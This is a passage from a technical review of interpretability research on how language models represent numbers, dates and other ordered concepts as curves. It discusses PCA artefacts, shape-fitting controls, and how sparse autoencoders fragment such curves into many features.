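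The most common failure is a near tie between candidate shapes. Tiblias and colleagues note that the shapes often differ very little in stress, so they repeated the cross-validation and applied significance tests before choosing one. Even a shape that fits clearly better than the others is only the best of those tested. The matrix W can also memorise, as an ordinary probe can, so the held-out examples should include values that never occurred in training.

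Structural probes apply the same idea to grammar. Training searches for a projection in which the squared distance between two words equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. Polar probes also fit angles, so that the direction from one word to another indicates the type of grammatical relation.

### Waves and horseshoes

A smooth curve in a PCA plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because PCA produces such curves from almost any sequence in which neighbouring points are similar. The standard example is a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Component k has a share of

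6/(π²k²)

of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The position along component k at step t of n is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

The first component therefore runs steadily from one end to the other, and the second goes out and comes back. If x is cos(πt/n), the second is proportional to 2x² − 1, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. In a test with 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched the formulas closely.

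The waves come from the table of similarities between the points. If the similarity of two points depends only on how many steps separate them, each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. Shifting a sine or cosine wave gives another wave of the same period, so the principal components of such a table are waves. They are exact waves if the sequence closes into a loop and approximate ones if it has two ends.

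Statisticians have long known the open version as the horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses the 2005 votes of the United States House of Representatives and shows that horseshoes generally appear when data have a hidden order but only the distances between near neighbours carry information. In economics, *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in drifting time series that have no common factors. The standard criteria for counting factors then report a few factors anyway.

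Neuroscientists have the same problem. Shinn described it in 2023 under the name "phantom oscillations", and Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, replied in support. They summarise Shinn's result as follows: signals that are smooth and shifted in time relative to one another give oscillating components, even if nothing in the data oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a small derivation for neurons that all respond with the same bump z(t), each with a slightly different delay τ. For small delays,

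z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

so PCA finds a component shaped like the bump and another shaped like its slope. A single signal then appears to have two or more dimensions. Dyer and Kording add that more elaborate methods are no safe way out, since one designed to find rotations has found them in data that had none.

This affects how to interpret several shapes reported in language models. Tiblias and colleagues list the years of the twentieth century as an example of a U-shaped representation, but PCA would also produce a U from a representation that merely drifts from year to year. Fitting a shape to the distances between points does not automatically avoid the problem. In a random walk, the typical distance between two points grows with the square root of the number of steps between them, so points half the sequence apart are typically 71% as far apart as the two ends. The figure is also 71%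 on a semicircle, but 50% on a line. A semicircle can therefore fit the distances better than a line even when the activations only drift.

Likewise, PCA will arrange the weekdays in a circle if days are less similar the further apart they are in the weekly cycle. The circle is then real, but it contains no information beyond those similarities.

Not every such curve should be dismissed, however. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that researchers may have read meaning into plots of activations across layers that look just like random walks. One commenter agreed but argued that the turning points of these curves can still line up with real stages in a process. A curve's frequency also helps to distinguish real structure from drift. Component k of a random walk completes k/2 cycles, so a wave with a period of ten numbers, which completes ten cycles between 0 and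 99, would be component 20 and have about 0.15% of the variance. Drift therefore cannot explain a strong period of 10 in GPT-J, though it could explain the period of 100, which completes only one cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark were themselves wary of such slow components.

### Controls for a fitted shape

Shuffling the labels is the most common control. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to numbers in a random order, patching in the fitted points no longer helped the model to add, so the helix is not so flexible that it fits anything. But shuffling destroys every kind of order. A random walk would also pass this control, because a smooth curve fits the walk's points much better in their true order than in a shuffled one.

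Holding out values tests whether the curve continues between the points used to fit it. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with only the period of 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. These numbers landed roughly where they should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. A drifting sequence would pass this test too, since each of its points lies close to its neighbours and the test used only the slow component. In a more demanding version, they fitted the full helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its points for the other 20%, and the helix still did better than PCA.

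Neither control distinguishes a specific shape from general smoothness. To show a specific shape, it has to fit the data better than a generic smooth curve with about the same number of terms, such as the polynomial in the table above. A nine-term polynomial can imitate a horseshoe but cannot follow ten turns of a helix, so the helix's large advantage over the polynomial on addition tasks is good evidence for the short periods. Researchers can also generate random walks with the same number of values, dimensions and typical step size as the real data, and analyze them the same way. If the walks give equally good curves, a random walk is enough to explain the curve in the model.

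### A four-stage test of shapes in arithmetic

Kumar and colleagues combined several of these controls in the four-stage test they used to get their results on GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. The models added and multiplied numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers recorded the activation at the equals sign, immediately before the answer, and kept only the problems the model solved. They tested 108 concepts, including the two numbers, their digits, the carries and the answer, at five layers of each model. They call each of the 1,620 combinations of concept, model and layer a cell. From the second stage on, they pooled the results for three versions of the activations: unchanged, with the answer token's output direction removed, and rescaled to the same length.

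To test whether a concept was decodable, they kept a direction if the averages for the concept's values varied more along it than in 99% of 1,000 shuffles of the labels. At least one direction survived in 1,445 of the 1,620 cells, the 89% mentioned earlier. Of the other 175 cells, 155 were excluded because they had too few problems per value, and only 20 failed the shuffling test. Because nearly every tested cell passed, passing is weak evidence about any one concept. About 80% of pairs of concepts in addition and 90% in multiplication also had directions that were more closely aligned than chance would predict.

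Within these directions, they compared a line, a circle, a helix, a torus, a circle with a drifting radius, and a helix with a changing radius, which they called a ribbon. They used a cubic polynomial as the generic smooth curve. They scored each candidate by its evidence, which is the probability of the observed activations averaged over all the ways of orienting and scaling the shape. Averaging penalises a flexible shape because most of its possible positions fit badly. A shape had to beat the polynomial by 5 nats, a factor of about 150, or by 10 nats if the concept had six or fewer values.

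The ribbon had the most evidence in 1,208 of 1,457 cells and the torus in 230. These are also the most flexible of the named shapes. Since the evidence adds up over thousands of problems, even a small departure from a simple helix can outweigh the penalty for a more complicated shape. The typical margin among the best-supported results was more than 10,000 nats, so the threshold of 5 hardly mattered. The plain helix on the list had only one period. The four-period helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark was not among the candidates, so the ribbon's success is not evidence against it.

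**Ownership.** This stage is the removal of related concepts described earlier. Kumar and colleagues listed the relatives of 46 of the 108 concepts in advance and calculated

Δ = (evidence gap before removal) − (evidence gap after removal)

where the evidence gap is the shape's lead over the polynomial. If Δ is negative, the lead has grown, and the concept owns its shape. Otherwise the shape counts as inherited. This was the verdict for 1,077 of 1,330 cells, or 81%.

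The sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20 is a clear example of ownership. Removing the directions for the two digits took away 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's lead grew from 29,580 to 55,758 nats, so the representation of the sum has a structure that the two digits do not account for.

A shape counts as inherited if its lead over the polynomial shrinks at all after the removal, even if it still beats the polynomial easily. So the 81% does not mean that four out of five shapes disappear without their relatives.

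The result also depends on which concepts are on the list. The test can wrongly class a shape as the concept's own if the list omits another concept that produces it, or as inherited if the removal takes away directions that belong to the concept itself. Sometimes two concepts are on each other's lists. For example, the test removes a number's digits when it examines the number, and removes the number when it examines one of its digits, so it can class both shapes as inherited even if the model represents one of them in its own right.

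A quantity determined by another almost inevitably inherits its directions. In multiplication, the answer ends in 1 only when the product of the two numbers' last digits is 1, 21 or 81. The average activation for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the average activations for those three products. Removing the directions for this product of last digits removes nearly everything that distinguishes the answer's last digit, regardless of how the model uses that digit. The results by type of concept fit this pattern.

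| Type of concept | Cells with a verdict | Owned | Passed all four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, minimum or difference of the two numbers | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Running sums | 180 | 49 | 7 |
| Digits of the two numbers | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Column sums | 151 | 30 | 7 |
| The two numbers | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Partial products | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| The sum in addition | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
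| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

To test whether the models use the information the probe finds, Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that lies in the probe's directions with its average, which removes the information about the value there. Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on average. Averaging only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, about 61% as much. The shape has at most five dimensions, compared with a median of nine for the probe, so a smaller space accounts for most of the effect. This proportion was 69% in GPT-J, 60% in Pythia and 42% in Llama.

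These averages include layers where the intervention had almost no effect. For the main concepts in GPT-J's addition, accuracy fell by less than two points at layer 4. At layer 14, removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 53 points, and removing only the shape's directions lowered it by 39.

They counted a shape as causally active if removing its directions changed the right answer's score by at least 0.5 more than removing random directions did. The random spaces had the same number of dimensions but contained much less of the activation's variance, which makes the comparison lenient. The intervention also removes the whole flat space around the curve, so it can show that the answer depends on those directions, but moving an activation along the curve would test the shape more directly.

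Inherited shapes were causally active in 42% of cases and owned shapes in 41%. A concept can therefore own a shape that the model does not seem to use, and an inherited shape can matter for the answer. Of the 253 owned shapes, 103 were causally active, and 46 of these also met the strictest standard of evidence for the shape. These were the only cells, out of 1,330, that passed all four stages. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, five of which passed in all three versions of the activations.

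## How a sparse dictionary breaks a curve into many features

How a sparse dictionary represents a curve depends on the dictionary's loss, which favours accurate reconstruction with few active features. A circle is simple enough that we can work out which dictionaries have the lowest loss, and the result explains why SAEs tend to use more features for a curve than the curve has dimensions.

### The loss on a circle

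Suppose that activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has m directions of length 1 at equal steps around the same circle. If only one feature may be active at a time, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest direction. For a point at an angle θ from that direction, the error is sin θ. The worst points lie midway between two directions, π/m radians from each, so

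worst error = sin(π/m)

Keeping the error to at most 10% of the radius takes 32 features, and keeping it to at most 1% takes 315. The formula applies to quantities that can take any value around the circle. The seven days of the week need only seven features, because each day can have its own direction.

With two active features, two directions at right angles would rebuild every point if activations could be negative. In an SAE they cannot, so two directions reach only the points in the wedge between them. Three directions at 120° to one another are enough, since every point then lies between two of them. The reconstruction is exact, but its cost varies. A point that lies on a direction needs a single feature with strength 1. A point midway between two directions needs both, each with strength 1/(2 cos(π/m)), so

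summed activation = 1/cos(π/m)

| Directions (m) | Worst error, one active | Highest summed activation, two active | Average summed activation, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

With two active features, every row has zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The penalty is proportional to the summed activation, which falls with every feature added to the dictionary. Most of the reduction comes from the early additions. Going from 3 features to 6 cuts the average penalty by a third, while going from 12 to 32 cuts it by only 2%.

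A TopK SAE has no such penalty. If it can use two active features for the circle, three directions reconstruct it as well as thirty. But all the concepts in a text share the k active features, and if only one is available for the circle, the error formula applies and more directions reduce the error again.

The encoder adds another constraint. With three directions, the strength of a feature has a kink where the point passes that feature's direction, because the other active feature changes from one neighbour to the other. A standard encoder computes each strength from a single linear function, which has no such kink. Four directions in two opposite pairs avoid this problem because their strengths are the positive parts of x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂, which a ReLU computes exactly.

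Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with a sum penalty on points from a unit circle. As the calculation suggests, adding features kept lowering the loss slightly, and the SAEs used dozens of features on the circle before the loss levelled off. Each feature was active on a shorter arc in larger dictionaries.

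### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, one small, fixed group of features rebuilds the whole manifold. If k is the dimension of the ambient subspace, there must be a group S of at most k features such that

‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold, where the sum runs only over the features in S and ε is the permitted error. The same features then serve as coordinates everywhere on the curve, and their strengths change smoothly along it.

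In tiling, different features cover different stretches of the manifold. Tiling is called shattering when the stretches hardly overlap, such as when a dictionary has one feature for each day of the week. In dilution, the stretches overlap a great deal, but no group of k features accounts for the manifold. For example, a dictionary might have features for the weekend, Friday to Sunday, Monday, and working days, with one or two active on any given day.

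The three cases differ in which features are active together. Under compact capture, the whole group tends to be active at once. Under shattering, the features exclude one another. Under dilution, some pairs are active together and others exclude each other. Methods for grouping features after training use these patterns.

Taken strictly, the definition of compact capture allows only two features, but a circle centred at zero needs at least three when activations cannot be negative. Two features are enough only if an offset moves the whole circle into the wedge between their directions.

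### A condition for compact capture

Bhalla and colleagues also prove when capture is possible. Let μ be the largest overlap |dᵢ·dⱼ| between any two different directions in the dictionary. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- k of the directions span the manifold's ambient subspace.
- μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ (here an error bound, unlike the λ in the SAE's loss).

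An idealised sparse coding procedure then captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. This holds because the directions overlap so little that two different sparse combinations cannot give nearly the same activation. Any accurate sparse reconstruction must therefore use the k directions that span the subspace and almost nothing else.

For a circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so any two directions must be between 70.5° and 109.5° apart. A plane has room for only two such directions. A third would be within 60° of one of them or of its opposite, which gives an overlap of at least 0.5. The theorem therefore assumes a dictionary that does not tile the circle. It leaves open whether training would produce one, and the sparsity penalty is a reason to doubt that it would.

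The idealised procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, also differs from an SAE. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts what the chosen directions explain, and repeats on the remainder, recalculating all the strengths at each step. These strengths can be negative, whereas a trained encoder computes all its strengths in one step and sets the negative ones to zero. The three directions at 120° and the two opposite pairs, which rebuild a circle without negative strengths, both violate the condition on μ, with overlaps of 0.5 and 1. The theorem describes what a dictionary's directions would allow a better encoder to do, and a low reconstruction error in an actual SAE does not establish capture.

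### Capture in synthetic data and in Llama

To see which case occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first built data with known manifolds. They used eight types, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, with six variants of each. They placed these 48 manifolds at random in 128 dimensions and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing 3 to 25 active features.

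For each manifold, they picked the few decoder directions that best explained it, set all other features to zero, and measured the R² of the reconstruction from the remaining features. The dictionary captured the manifolds best with about four active features. With fewer, several unrelated manifolds shared the same features, and with far more, many redundant features were active at every point.

Even the best setting, with four active features, cannot rebuild most of the mixtures exactly, because the ambient subspaces of four manifolds together have between 10 and 11 dimensions on average. The features' pattern of joint activity was clearest with 8 to 16 active. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, since the 48 ambient subspaces need 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available. By the paper's own definition there was therefore no superposition, although subspaces placed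 at random do overlap.

For real activations, they trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with 500 million tokens of text: the standard SAE with a sum penalty, TopK, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens), JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Each dictionary had 32,768 or 65,536 features. The concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years.

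None of the types achieved compact capture. As Bhalla and colleagues added features one at a time, the explained variance kept rising and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's ambient dimension, which they classify as dilution. Some of the extra features may come from the prompts, since the weekday prompts also mentioned a time of day, which needs its own features. The prompts are unlikely to explain all of the excess, because individual features clearly covered different parts of the curves.

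The clearest example is the curve for years, where many dictionaries had some features that responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. A year's position on the curve is then spread over several features, none of which determines much of it alone. Goodfire's example from the temperature curve is a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests that the features belong to one continuous scale.

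### Assumptions built into each type of SAE

The shape of the pieces depends on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the region in which a feature is active to derive each type's assumptions about concepts. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only if it is among the k largest, so its region depends on the other features and consists of wedges that start at the origin. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle, but they give every activation the same number of active features, however many dimensions its concepts have.

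Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, some clusters lay far from the origin and others close to it, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the fraction of its activations that are correct with the fraction of the cluster's points it detects, and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no single k can suit both a line and a torus. The other SAE types used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

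The flat boundary also matters for curves, because concepts vary in intensity, and a feature that covers a narrow arc at one radius won't cover the same arc at another. A ReLU feature that covers 15° on either side of its direction on a circle of radius 1 has a threshold of cos 15°, or about 0.97. With the same threshold, the feature covers 61° on either side at radius 2 and is never active at radius 0.5.

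This probably explains the most important counter-evidence in Michaud and colleagues' study. When they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, which matches the opposite pairs described above. They consider a varying radius more realistic than a fixed one, but they tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Biases aside, scaling an activation does not change which k features are largest, so a TopK SAE could keep tiling at any radius. When Bhalla and colleagues plotted the most active feature around Llama's weekdays, they saw angular sectors for TopK and straight boundaries for the standard SAE.

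Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which a feature's strength depends on the distance between the activation and a learned point. The strengths are never negative and always add up to one. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, and its features were also the most specific in a test on DINOv2, an image model. Hindupur and colleagues point out that the tests used mutually exclusive concepts.

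This design has trouble with concepts that occur together. If each activation is the sum of a weekday vector and a language vector, an SAE whose features are directions can represent seven days and five languages with 12 features, while a dictionary of points needs up to 35, one for each combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and both stay away from zero, points that cover their sum well cannot lie close to either manifold. On Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% or more for the five other types of SAE.

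### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries also fragment concepts whose representations don't form a curve. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. "Mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with uppercase "L". This split does little harm, since the two features together still cover the letter.

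Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general feature stays off in some cases where it should be active because a more specific feature supplies its direction instead. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on the word "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with a linear probe for the first letter, but the feature was about five times as active as the general feature usually was, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with s" direction. Switching off the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it.

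The cause is the same arithmetic as on the circle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the argument with two perpendicular directions, w₁ and w₂, where the second concept occurs only together with the first. Let w₁ stand for "starts with s" and w₂ for whatever else is particular to "short". The activation for "short" is then w₁ + w₂. Two separate features rebuild it with strengths of 1 and 1, a sum of 2. A single feature along w₁ + w₂ rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors giving "short" a combined feature and switching the general one off, just as it favors giving a point midway between two directions its own direction. In a TopK SAE, the combined feature takes up one of the k places instead of two.

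Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. These are probably underestimates, because the measure counts a case only if the general feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly dominates.

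Absorption could leave gaps in the features that tile a curve. A feature for the 1940s might be off for 1945 because that year has its own feature. A plot of the decade feature against the year would then show a gap that doesn't come from the model's representation. *C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to losses computed on each activation separately, and reports that penalizing inconsistency across activations reduces both without worsening reconstruction.

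The features for a single concept can change with the surrounding text. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added compatible adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and found that features active on the noun alone became inactive. This is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because every newly active feature displaces another. Some of the features that mark a point on a curve in one sentence may therefore be missing in the next.

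### How many features a manifold takes up

Every feature spent on tiling a common curve is unavailable for something rarer. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ features, training minimises

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to the dictionary size N

and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on that concept. A concept with a single direction needs one feature and gains nothing from a second, so a larger dictionary simply adds rarer concepts. A manifold can go on gaining. Suppose that its loss falls as n^−β and that the frequencies of the concepts fall as i^−(1+α) from the most common to the rarest. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

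N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In a simulation in which only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts, and most of the remaining features represented parts of the manifold.

The dimension of the manifold strongly affects β. Halving the distance between neighbouring tiles takes twice as many features on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions, so the loss falls more slowly with dictionary size when the dimension is higher. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) found this pattern in 150 synthetic manifolds. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly reconstruction improved with dictionary size, while curvature determined how much error remained in the largest dictionary.

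It is unclear whether real SAEs waste features this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from the activation frequencies in two Gemma dictionaries, but the slopes they report, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their own formula. Another estimate, based on how language model loss falls with model size, gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34, which is still above β. If the radius varies, however, β is effectively very large, because the SAE's loss stops falling after a few features.

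Comparing the features' directions is a more direct check. Thirty-two features evenly spaced around a circle are 11° apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If thousands of features tiled a few low-dimensional manifolds, many would have a neighbour this close. In Gemma dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 features whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined more closely, the neighbours of these features were never active. An image model had many more close pairs, though some may be duplicates. In language models, curves do get split into many features, but there is little sign that these features take up most of a dictionary.

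### Disagreement between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way, but that its features should not be treated as the list of features the model really uses.

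Bhalla and colleagues reply that such disagreement is to be expected when representations are curved. If activations lie evenly around a circle, turning all m directions by the same angle changes neither the error nor the penalty. Training runs with different seeds can therefore learn different sets of directions to cover the same circle. On this view, the choice of individual features is arbitrary, though they span the same subspace in each run.

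Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this idea with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as present in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in that run. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Together, they occupied a smaller subspace than the stable features, and the main directions of that subspace in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs.

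This only partly supports the reply. The shared subspace had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, far more than the two dimensions of a circle's plane. It could be made up of many small subspaces, but the measurement does not establish that. If each run tiled a circle with four or more evenly spaced directions, they would not be counted as unstable, because every direction from one run would be within 45° of some direction from the other, which gives a similarity above 0.7.

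In a simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane, and features from that plane recurred only about 25% of the time. The learned directions therefore cannot have formed an even ring in the plane. The researchers say their results do not prove that every unstable feature comes from a shared subspace.

The sparsity rule makes a large difference to stability, as their comparison on the same layer shows.

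| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a reason for this difference. In many models, a few extremely large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single straight line. A dictionary can rebuild that line with one aligned feature or with several slanted ones whose sideways parts cancel. Two features slanted by an angle φ to either side need a summed activation of 1/cos φ, compared with 1 for the aligned feature. A sum penalty is therefore lower for the aligned feature, while under TopK both solutions are equally good and each seed ends up with a different set.

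In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Adding a sum penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of these top features that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. These results qualify the finding that unstable features matter little, at least for the features researchers are most likely to select. The dominant direction explains only part of the disagreement between runs. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top features recurred, but the rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

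An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its features are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the large run, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

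Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE on Llama. The SAEs' decoder directions matched poorly, as did their activations on random text, but on points from one known manifold, their activations arranged the points in much the same way. Because the comparison was between types, it does not directly measure how similarly two SAEs of the same type, trained from different seeds, represent a curve.

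## Recovering whole curves from dictionary features

Researchers have tried to recover fragmented curves in two ways. One is to search a trained dictionary for groups of features that represent parts of the same curve. The other is to train a dictionary in which each unit is a block of several directions, so that a single unit can represent a whole curve.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

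Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping features with similar decoder directions. This works when a dictionary covers a circle densely, because neighbouring features then point almost the same way. It works less well when each feature covers a large part of the circle. With one feature for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. Under compact capture, the two directions that span the circle's plane can be at right angles, which gives them a similarity of 0, about the same as for two unrelated features.

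Training can even push related features apart, as Costa and Tolooshams (2026) showed in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. Take an SAE that has no bias and uses the same directions, all of length one, in its encoder and decoder. If the activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, the encoder's reading for the first feature is

d₁·x = f₁ + (d₁·d₂)f₂

This equals f₁ only if the two directions are at right angles, so training reduces the overlap between features that are active together. Features that are never active together can overlap freely. SAEs trained on Pythia-160M showed the same tendency, although more overlap remained in those with a bias or a separate encoder. In the constrained kind of SAE, features that jointly represent a curve should therefore have dissimilar directions.

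### Grouping by joint activity with an Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. Features that share a manifold may be active together, as in compact capture, or exclude each other, as in shattering. Both patterns differ from what unrelated features would produce by chance.

But counting how often two features are on together is misleading. A feature that is on for almost every token will be on together with nearly every other feature. Two features can also coincide only because both accompany a third. For example, a feature for accented letters and one for Paris may both be common in French text but otherwise unrelated.

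The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, can separate these effects. Bhalla and colleagues first discard the strengths of the features and set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is on and to −1 if it is off. They then fit a probability to every pattern of ons and offs:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The second sum runs over all pairs of features. The firing bias hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is on overall, so a feature that is on everywhere gets a large bias and needs no strong couplings. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between features i and j. If feature j switches from off to on with all others unchanged, the odds that feature i is on change by a factor of exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and −0.5 divides them by 7.4. A coupling of zero means the two features are independent once the states of all the others are known. If the dictionary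 has a feature for French, the coupling between the features for accented letters and Paris can therefore be zero.

Fitting the formula exactly would require summing over every possible pattern, and a dictionary of only 512 features has 2⁵¹² of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead choose the biases and couplings that best predict each feature's state from the states of the others, which amounts to a set of linked logistic regressions. They add a penalty to keep the couplings from fitting noise in the sample.

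To find the groups, they take the absolute values of the couplings, so strong negative couplings count as much as strong positive ones. They then use a clustering algorithm to identify sets of features that are strongly linked to each other but weakly linked to other features. Finally, they check each group by applying PCA to the strengths of its features and looking for a few components that stand out clearly from the rest.

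The size of a group and the signs of its couplings suggest how the dictionary represents the manifold. A small group with mostly positive couplings indicates compact capture. A large group indicates shattering if its couplings are mostly negative and dilution if they are mixed.

The method has two statistical weaknesses. A zero coupling guarantees independence only if every combination of active and inactive features can occur, which is impossible in a TopK SAE because at most k features are active at once. Exclusion is also hard to detect between rare features. If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens, they should coincide about 100 times in a million tokens, so a count of zero is evidence of exclusion. If each is active on 0.01%, they should coincide only five times in 500 million tokens. A more general feature, such as one for all weekdays, would help because the model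 could then compare the two rare features among weekday tokens.

### Tests of the grouping

To compare ways of grouping features, Bhalla and colleagues used three known manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B: colours, days and temperature. They picked the three features that best explained each manifold, then calculated five measures of similarity for every pair of the nine features.

| Measure | What it compares | Did it separate the three groups? |
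|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | The features' directions | No |
| Pearson correlation | The features' strengths | No |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature is on when the other is | Yes, among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | Direct relation, given all other features | Yes, among the clearest |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint activity relative to chance | Not ranked |

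This was a small test, with 9 pairs inside the groups and 27 between them, and the researchers judged the separation by looking at heat maps. It supports grouping features by joint activity rather than by direction, but gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to calculate.

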